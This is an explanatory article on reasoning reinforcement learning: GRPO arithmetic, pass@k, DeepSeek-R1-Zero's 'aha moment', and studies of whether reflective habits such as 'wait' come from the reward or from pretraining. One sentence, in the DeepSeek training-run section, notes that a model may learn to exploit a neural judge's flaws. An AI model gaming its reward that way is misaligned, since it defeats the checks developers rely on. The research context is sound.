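# Problem-solving strategies that language models acquire in reasoning training without being shown them

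## Reasoning training and what counts as an undemonstrated strategy

Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model writes out its reasoning on a problem, gives a final answer, and receives a reward when an automatic checker accepts that answer. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to succeed with this method, and the rest of the industry soon followed. This outcome reward depends only on the final answer and carries no information about how to reach it. Yet models trained this way check their own results, test fast programs against slow and reliable ones, and combine several steps of an argument. Both developers and outside researchers report that the training never showed the models how to do these things.

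Each of these habits is a strategy, meaning a reusable way of approaching a class of problems rather than a single right answer or a frequently used phrase. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training creates such strategies or mostly brings out ones the model had already learned. The answer matters for forecasting what the next round of training will add.

### Three ways to train a language model

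Developers train a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result, before any training for conversation or reasoning, is called a base model. It has already learned from a great deal of mathematics and code, and from many explanations of how people solved problems. Some developers end pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which uses selected data that often includes worked reasoning.

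The usual next stage is imitation of worked examples. Lambert uses the problem of finding the sum of all the prime numbers below 20. A worked example might list the eight primes and add them one at a time to reach 77, and imitation raises the probability of every token in that solution. Suppose the model, on its own, would sometimes pair 3 with 17, 7 with 13 and 11 with 19, get 70 from the pairs, and add the leftover 2 and 5. That also makes 77, and it is quicker, but imitation does not reinforce it because this kind of training never evaluates what the model would have written. A model trained on examples may still generalise and do things the examples never did, but nothing in the procedure favours a new method because it works.

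In reasoning training, the model writes its own solution and the checker compares the final number with 77, so the pairing method gets the same reward as the list. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. Lambert describes a cycle of sampling many answers, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same problems, whereas imitation takes one or two passes. A method that no example contained can therefore earn a reward if it appears in the model's own output and leads to answers the checker accepts.

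*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes all these methods as making pieces of text more or less likely. They differ in where the text comes from and how strongly each update changes its probability. Imitation makes all the text in a dataset more likely, with weight 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses the model's own rollouts (a rollout is one complete attempt at a problem), makes the correct ones more likely with equal weight and discards the rest. It too can pick up a method that the model found by chance, but it learns nothing from failed attempts. Reinforcement learning makes good rollouts more likely and bad ones less likely. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments on a small model, rejection fine-tuning worked better with rollouts from the current model than with rollouts only from the starting model, and reinforcement learning worked better than either.

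DeepSeek later took the idea further with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a base model that began reasoning training without first being shown worked examples. This approach is known as zero-RL. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company said it chose this approach because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model tried.

### One step of GRPO

The algorithm behind both DeepSeek projects is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. A step begins with the model writing a group of rollouts for the same problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 for each of 32 problems at every step. The checker then gives each rollout a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (DeepSeek also paid a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper tags, which the arithmetic here leaves out.) Next comes the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse a rollout did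 than its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The mean serves as a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does on this problem. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network of comparable size to estimate the baseline, and GRPO avoids this extra computation by using the other rollouts. The update applies the advantage A_i to every token of rollout *i*, making those tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two further terms keep the update small by capping the size of the change and penalizing drift from a reference model.

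If 2 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 2/16, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, about +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33, about −0.38. The two large positive advantages and the fourteen small negative ones sum to zero.

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
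|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

Some implementations differ slightly. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), for instance, uses the sample standard deviation plus a tiny constant, which would turn +2.65 into about +2.56.

Suppose both correct rollouts substituted their result back into the original equation and none of the fourteen wrong ones did. The update makes the substitution more likely, along with everything else in those two rollouts, including any irrelevant quirks, because GRPO doesn't isolate the sentence that led to the reward. Models learn undemonstrated strategies solely because, over many thousands of problems, these updates keep reinforcing habits that accompany success, while their effects on accidental habits tend to cancel out.

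Reasoning training depends on a reliable checker. *Luck Is Not Skill* considers groups of eight correct rollouts graded by a checker that errs 2% of the time. In 15% of these groups, the checker marks at least one rollout wrong, but not all of them. If it marks only one wrong, that rollout receives a penalty of −2.47 for a correct answer.

If none of the 16 rollouts is correct, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. In practice the advantage is zero, either because the denominator includes a small constant or because the code has an explicit rule, as in *TRCA* (2026). The model therefore learns nothing from the difference between an attempt that was one line short of a solution and one that was gibberish. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems of this kind the dead zone. The zone is large, since ordinary GRPO solved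 only about 35% of that study's hard problem set within 16 attempts.

Groups in which every rollout is correct provide no learning signal either, so *DAPO* (2025) filters out both kinds and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that, for a problem the model solves with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts needed to get both a success and a failure is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. This is 3 attempts when *p* is one half, about 8 when it is one in eight, and about 1,000 when it is one in a thousand.

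Dividing by the standard deviation reinforces a lone success among 16 attempts nearly four times as strongly as a success in an evenly split group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this as a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, so 2 successes in 16 attempts give +0.875 for each success and −0.125 for each failure. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the original formula with large groups weights an improvement on each problem by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that problem. This weight is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds once in a hundred tries.

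This scaling presumably helps a rare strategy when one appears, but the main limit is how often that happens. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, a hard problem produced a usable update 2.14 times per run on average, compared with 5.26 for an easy one. When a hard problem did produce an update, the scaling factor was only about 17% larger than for an easy problem.

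*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found another bias in GRPO, which divides each rollout's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains. This bias alone can make responses grow longer during training, so longer responses are not by themselves evidence of a new strategy.

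### Measuring what a model can do in several tries

Since reasoning training feeds on successes that may be rare, researchers need a measure of rare success. The standard one is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Simply drawing *k* attempts and seeing whether one succeeds is noisy. They instead drew a larger number *n* of attempts, counted the correct ones, *c*, and computed

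pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the probability that a random handful of *k* attempts contains only failures. With the 16 rollouts from before, 2 of them correct, and *k* = 4, there are 1,820 possible handfuls, of which 1,001 contain only failures. So pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 0.45. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.125 and compute 1 − 0.875⁴, which gives 0.41. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased, and it comes out too low on average.

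Codex, the model in that study, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. One problem printed in the paper had a success rate of 0.005 per attempt, so at least one of a hundred attempts would solve it about 39% of the time. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the samples are. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, so a low pass@100 may reflect the sampling settings as much as the model.

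*DeepSeekMath* made early use of pass@k. Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance when the researchers took a majority vote over its answers, but it did not improve pass@k. They concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding to the model's fundamental abilities. Making a model use an existing ability more reliably is called elicitation. The researchers suggested that their set-up may have contributed to the result, because it took training questions only from the earlier imitation stage and used a simple sampling method.

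Pass@k, though, counts correct answers regardless of the strategy used. A base model may reach 77 by luck or by using the long list, and never by pairing. To tell whether the base model had the strategy, researchers have to read its successful attempts and sort them by method.

### Four meanings of "nobody demonstrated it"

A strategy is undemonstrated when the training examples do not show it, so the term means little unless the examples are specified. In reports about language models, it can refer to at least four claims, which need different evidence.

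The weakest claim is that the strategy was absent from the post-training examples, the worked solutions that the model imitated between pretraining and reasoning training. Someone with a complete list of those examples could check this. The claim is automatically true under zero-RL, which uses no such examples, but it needs checking for the released model DeepSeek-R1, because DeepSeek began that model's training with thousands of examples of a conversational style of reasoning. When the developer of a commercial model doesn't publish this data, outsiders have to rely on what the developer says.

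Showing that a strategy was absent from the pretraining text is much harder. Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 of their test problems by hand because the public code they had trained on already contained solutions to problems from many sources, including more than ten repositories of answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Even then, they did not guarantee that the problems were new. A strategy is harder to search for than a problem because it has no fixed wording and may appear in a different subject. Supporting the claim would require access to the whole corpus, including mid-training data, and a search that recognises a method under any description. The alternative is to invent a task whose rules appear nowhere in the corpus. School textbooks commonly teach students to check an answer by substituting it back, so the claim that this strategy was absent can be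 rejected without a search.

Another claim is that the base model almost never produces the strategy. This differs from the previous claim because a base model may never use a method that its training text described many times, or may put together a method that the text never described. Testing the claim requires a large number of samples from the base model, taken on the same problems at reasonable settings and sorted by method. If a thousand attempts show no trace of the strategy, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Training can reward a strategy only if the model samples it, but a long run gives even a rare strategy many chances to appear. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, more than five million in all, so a strategy that appeared once in 100,000 attempts would have come up around fifty times.

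The strongest-sounding claim is that the strategy was unknown to people. The evidence for this comes from experts and a literature search, and has little to do with how the model was trained. A base model can be capable of producing a method new to the world within a few hundred tries, and a particular system can learn a centuries-old method entirely through reward.

### Precedents in games

Game-playing systems supplied the first clear cases. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Google put the chance of a human playing its move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had started from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that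 were previously unknown. AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, discovered the twelve openings most popular among human players (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). People already knew these openings well, but AlphaZero had not been shown them. At OpenAI, simulated agents played hide-and-seek with rewards for hiding and finding but none for touching objects (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had found that they could climb onto a box and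 ride it across the floor to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking up the boxes as well.

AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents trained without any human play, so their strategies came from the rules, the reward and a lot of practice. AlphaGo is closer to a language model because it learned from human examples first. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained it on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the expert's move 57.0% of the time, and then had it play against itself for wins and losses. It is still possible to say how unusual a given move is, because Go has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a large record of human games. This is harder for reasoning in words, because there is no list of legal moves, the same strategy can take any number of forms, and the base model was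 trained on more human text than anyone could have read. When a language model begins to check its work during reasoning training, the reward may have built the habit out of smaller pieces, or it may have made a habit copied from human text more likely. Either history can produce the same words in the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before its answer.

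## Self-correction in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of a language model that began to correct itself during reasoning training. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that the model had started re-examining its earlier steps and trying other approaches, without worked examples or instructions to do so. Other researchers tested the base model and found that it already corrected itself sometimes. How much reinforcement learning added depends on the base model's training data and what the model could already produce.

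### The training run

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. The company had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, with a cutoff of July 2024. DeepSeek put every training problem into the same short prompt, which introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant and stated that the assistant first thinks the problem through and then answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company deliberately left out any request to reflect or use a particular strategy because it wanted to see what would develop without one.

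The prompt still had some influence. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that, of several base models, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a question presented on its own, but it answered more often with DeepSeek's prompt. A prompt that mentions thinking may also steer a base model towards text in which people think aloud, though neither study tested this.

Neither the accuracy reward nor the format reward, which required the proper tags, depended on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek left out proofs because it could not easily determine whether they were correct. It also chose not to use a neural network as the judge because it had found that a model may learn to exploit the judge's flaws during large-scale training.

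The full run of 10,400 steps took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs and cost an estimated $202,000, not counting pretraining. GRPO penalizes a model for drifting from a reference model, but DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The January version of the paper gave the final figure as 71.0%. The exam took place before the base model's cutoff, so its training data could have included the answers. DeepSeek had removed pretraining texts that shared ten consecutive words with its test questions, but it acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases. Memorised answers probably don't explain much of the gain, since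 the later model DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of the 2025 exam, which came out after its training.

DeepSeek also tracked accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems that people had graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. On levels 1 to 3, accuracy soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. Most of the improvement therefore came on the harder problems. But an average of 55% could mean that the model solved every level 5 problem about half the time, or that it always solved about half of them and never the rest. The curves therefore don't show whether the model became more reliable or learned to solve problems it previously couldn't.

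### Reflective words and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek documented the change in behaviour by counting words that suggest reflection. Three experts each listed such words, then merged their lists into a single list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words gradually rose during training to between five and seven times its initial level.

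Some of these words are poor evidence of reflection. "But" and "however" occur in any argument, and "evaluate" is a routine instruction in mathematics. The responses also grew much longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that, on the same 500 MATH questions, correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. DeepSeek describes its own figure as a count and mentions no adjustment for length. If it counted words per response, the extra length could account for the whole increase in these words, in which case the model would still be checking more per problem but not more often in a given length of text.

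Length explains the pattern of "wait" less convincingly. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in Nature in September, characterises the model's "aha moment" by this sudden increase.

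The phrase comes from a response that an intermediate version of the model wrote. The problem asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squared both sides, isolated the remaining root and squared again, which gave

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

DeepSeek-R1-Zero then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began reworking the problem step by step.

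This was a sensible place to stop and check, because squaring an equation can introduce false solutions, and here it introduces three. The left-hand side factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a), whose four real roots add up to 0. Only one of them, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, solves the original equation, so adding up all four would give the wrong answer. It is unclear whether the model had detected this problem. DeepSeek published only part of the response, in which the second attempt squares both sides as the first did, and the extract ends with a suggestion to square them again. It shows the model starting over, but not finding or fixing an error.

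A model can learn to correct itself without adopting a conversational tone, as happened in a replication mentioned in *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025). The released model, DeepSeek-R1, got its tone partly from demonstrations. DeepSeek had people rewrite some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style, used a language model to produce more in the same style, and trained DeepSeek-R1 on the results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas DeepSeek-R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek cautions that these vivid patterns mainly reflect its own engineering. The outcome reward was therefore not the only reason the public chatbot interrupted itself.

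### The longer limit at step 8,200

At training step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length. *DeepSeek-R1* links this change to a jump in both accuracy and response length. The model's use of the word "wait" surged at nearly the same time.

The longer limit might have encouraged the model to use the word. Under the old limit, a rollout that started over late in its reasoning could run out of room before reaching an answer and get no reward. With twice the room, it could still reach a correct answer and be rewarded. But the only evidence for this is the timing of the surge, and DeepSeek reports no comparison run that kept the old limit. The word had also begun to appear thousands of steps earlier. The surge could be due to the longer limit, to a stage the model would have reached anyway, or to both.

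### What the base model had read

DeepSeek pretrained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and says it did not deliberately add synthetic text. But a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* discloses that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. The corpus also contained a lot of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek believes exposed the base model to a significant volume of reasoning traces. According to DeepSeek, this exposure allowed the base model to generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

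Press reports in January 2025 had raised the possibility that DeepSeek trained R1 directly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. For pretraining, the dates offer some support. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months after the base model's cutoff, so the answers on those web pages should have come from earlier models.

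DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a much smaller base model released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates of zero-RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the conventionally trained version. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model that was never trained on the output of a reasoning model. But Qwen2-Math-7B was presumably trained on plenty of human mathematics, including examples of people checking their work. DeepSeek also reported only the model's accuracy, not how often it corrected itself.

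### What the base model already wrote

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports the most direct test, which was to run the base model itself. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3-Base the 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's own prompt and looked for self-reflection in the responses. They searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and also had GPT-4o-mini judge each response, so that each method could catch the other's mistakes. They left "wait" out of the search because it produced too many false positives, so DeepSeek's use of the word as a marker of self-reflection calls for caution.

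The base model did reflect on its work. On a question about the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", abandoned its calculation, and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries. In another response, it suggested looking for an error and rechecking the problem's conditions. A third example is weaker because the model wrote "Aha!" while manipulating sines to introduce a new idea rather than to correct a mistake.

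These results show that the base model could reflect, but they are less informative about how often it did. The researchers drew eight responses to each question and counted the question if at least one contained reflection. Under that rule, a model that reflects in only 5% of its responses would be counted as reflecting on about 34% of the questions. The results are therefore compatible with a large increase in reflection during training, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did reflect more often than its base model.

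The researchers then tested whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when they contained reflection. They took the questions on which the model had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

This does not show that reflection is useless, because a model may be more likely to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly, which would make reflection look less helpful than it is. The researchers also noted that reflection might help during training by making the model explore more, even if it doesn't make the finished model more accurate. Measuring its effect would require adding or removing reflection at the same point in the same attempt.

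Higher accuracy does not establish that the model's reflection is useful. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature paper, points out that the reward also reinforces the tangents and dead ends in a successful response. Reflective passages could therefore become more common without helping the model reach correct answers.

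### What survives of the original claim

DeepSeek's claim is correct in the sense that no worked examples taught the model to reflect between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reflection was not directly rewarded either, yet it became much more common while accuracy on hard problems rose sharply. Reinforcement learning did not create self-correction, however, since the base model had been trained on many examples of reasoning and already corrected itself sometimes. Reinforcement learning is more likely to have added the frequent use of "wait", though Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited, Not Invented* that zero-RL rarely introduced the word in other open models whose base versions did not use it.

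An intermediate possibility is that the base model could already attempt a solution, check it and start again, but could not combine these steps into a long procedure. Writing "let's try again" once is easier than sustaining thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and fresh starts that end in the right answer. The word counts and the search for reflective phrases cannot settle this, because they record that a step occurred but not how the model used it.

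The outcome also depended heavily on the base model. DeepSeek first tried the same approach on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Both models tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. DeepSeek attributes the difference to the capacity of the larger models, but Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, even though it was no bigger than the smaller of those two models. Its pretraining on mathematics probably helped.

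A base model that responds well to reinforcement learning may still miss more effective reasoning strategies that it could learn from examples. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model to imitate responses from the larger DeepSeek-R1, the model scored 72.6%.

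## Where reflective behaviour enters a model's training

DeepSeek-V3-Base occasionally corrected itself before any reasoning training, so it must have picked up the behaviour while learning from text. Researchers would need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, to find out when this happened, but most developers who publish a model release only the final version.

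Researchers with a full set of checkpoints can use provenance tracing to find when a model acquired a behaviour. They give every checkpoint the same kind of problem, sample its responses and look for the earliest stage at which the behaviour appears. A behaviour that appears before reasoning training cannot have come from the reward. If it first appears during reasoning training, it probably came from the reward, although the base model may have produced it too rarely to appear in the samples.

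Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best material for studying where reflective behaviour enters training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers released data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of development. They also released zero-RL models, named RL-Zero, so that others could study how the base model's data affects the result. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used the same family to trace a different property, the variety of a model's answers.

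### Recovering from mistakes during pretraining

In an early study, *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI tested whether 40 pretraining checkpoints of the older Olmo 2 models could recover from errors on six sets of problems. Each problem came with reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait,". In one version of the test, the company planted small errors in correct reasoning, and in the other it used the checkpoint's own failed attempt.

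The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and from at least one of its own errors in 154. A single recovery is a low bar. Better evidence is that accuracy on the planted errors rose steadily with the amount of pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and the logarithm of computation.

Essential AI counted every correct answer as reflection, even when the response never mentioned a mistake, so a model that ignored the flawed reasoning and solved the problem from scratch would count. The prompt also supplied the word "Wait,". The experiment therefore shows that models can recover from errors long before reinforcement learning when prompted to reconsider, but not that they reconsider without prompting. Kou and colleagues later found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 base model wrote "wait" only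 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and that the finished models built on it did not write the word at all.

### The history of one word

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou and colleagues measured how often 120 released or final models used the word "wait", and grouped the models by how their developers had trained them. They sampled solutions to problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and counted every spelling of "wait" per 1,000 tokens so that longer responses would not inflate the figure. They treated a rate below 0.05, or one occurrence in 20,000 tokens, as near-absence.

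Eighteen of the models were trained with zero-RL from base models that lacked the word "wait". In 17 of them, the rate of "wait" stayed below 0.05, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. One of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, wrote the word 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Kou and colleagues counted a released model only if they could reproduce at least half of its published accuracy and few of its responses reached the length limit. Without that condition, the rate stayed below 0.05 in 22 of 23 models.

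| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL: Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Zero-RL: Mistral-Small-24B | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Zero-RL: General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's traces: Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Mid-training: Olmo 3 7B | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
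| RL-Zero: Olmo 3 7B | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Imitation had the opposite effect. Developers had fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, each starting from a model that did not use the word, and 13 of the 14 began using it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, favoured "but" and "perhaps" as openings. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's choice of words follows the traces it imitated.

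In Olmo 3, the rate of the word rose a hundredfold during mid-training, which used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 6 trillion used in the main part of pretraining. The mid-training data included reasoning traces, so although Olmo 3's RL-Zero models were not trained on worked examples between the base model and reinforcement learning, their base model had already learned from many.

The jump is harder to interpret than it looks. At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model solved only 0.1% of the problems, so it may rarely have written anything like a solution in which "wait" could occur. Kou and colleagues also tie the change to a stage of training, not to particular documents. Human annotators examined 27 uses of the word from after mid-training and judged only 15 to be reflective.

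General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B is the one exception among the zero-RL runs. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it about once in 3,400, mostly to begin a correction. The result held under other sampling settings. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, whose developers had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic data late in pretraining. In their own zero-RL run from the same base, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 and then fell back to 0.03, which supports a weaker version of this explanation. So reward can bring out a word that the base model almost never uses, but whether it does depends on the details of training.

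### What reward does to a word the model already has

During Olmo 3's RL-Zero training, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at about 12.4. In MiMo-7B, another model whose base already used "wait", the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62 under its developers' zero-RL recipe. But reward for correct answers does not by itself make a model use "wait" more often. When Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without the drift penalty, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas the released recipe had raised it to 1.58 times by the same step.

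Reinforcement learning can even remove the word "wait" from a model's responses. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use the word, on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. They predicted that reinforcement learning would increase the use of the word, but after 400 steps it did not occur once in three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Training might have favoured shorter responses, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had been hitting the length limit, but the word also disappeared in a rerun with a much higher limit.

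To find out what "wait" signals, Kou and colleagues used an injected-error test. They took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error in it. The model continued both versions, and they recorded whether "wait" or a similar expression appeared within the next two sentences. A useful alarm has a high hit rate (HR) after errors and a low false-alarm rate (FA) after correct steps. The standard measure of how well it separates the two is

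d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

where *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the Olmo 3 base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct steps, so d′ is −0.07 + 0.85, or about 0.77. After RL-Zero the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%, and d′ was 1.29.

The trained model raised more false alarms but caught many more errors, and "wait" became a better indicator of errors. Kou and colleagues had expected the word to lose its connection with errors as it became more common. Their result is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning changed when the model reconsidered and not just how often it used a stock phrase, but it comes from a single training run and covers only planted arithmetic errors. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on traces, it left the sensitivity index d′ nearly unchanged.

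### Large gains without the word

Seventeen models became much better at mathematics without learning to write "wait". In the three runs where Kou and colleagues looked for substitutes, the models did not switch to "hmm" or "hold on" either. The improvement therefore did not require the word, but a model can check a result without announcing it, so we can't tell from the word counts which strategies improved.

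Some of the gain may not come from learning strategies. In one of the runs by Kou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 16.9% to 76.0% on MATH-500. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that the same base model scores 69.0% when given the question without a surrounding prompt. The two studies sampled responses differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the 59-point rise could come from learning to answer properly under the training prompt. Open-Reasoner-Zero's starting score of 10.8% also depends on the set-up, since its base model scored 35.8% and 50.4% in others.

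### Four behaviours in a number game

Earlier research counted behaviours instead of words. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, labelled each response for four behaviours. Backward chaining works back from the target. If the target is 32 and one of the four numbers is 4, for example, the other three have to make 8. Subgoal setting picks an intermediate result to reach, such as that 8. Verification compares a result with the target, and backtracking abandons an approach that isn't working.

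Two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen began to improve around step 30, when it also began verifying and backtracking more, while Llama did little of either throughout. Qwen had already used all four behaviours more often than Llama before training.

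Later in the run, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of explicit checks would fall at this point, although the model was still testing candidates against the target.

Comparing two models cannot show that the behaviours caused the difference, so Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on example traces before reinforcement learning. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote these traces to display chosen combinations of behaviours, always including backtracking. Llama primed with these traces matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples instead contained empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so it had not been held back by a lack of room for a longer response.

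Priming worked just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Llama had evidently learned from the examples how to search, and reinforcement learning could then reward the searches that succeeded. After priming with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Gandhi and colleagues obtained a similar improvement when they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical text rich in the four behaviours, but not when they used comparable text without them.

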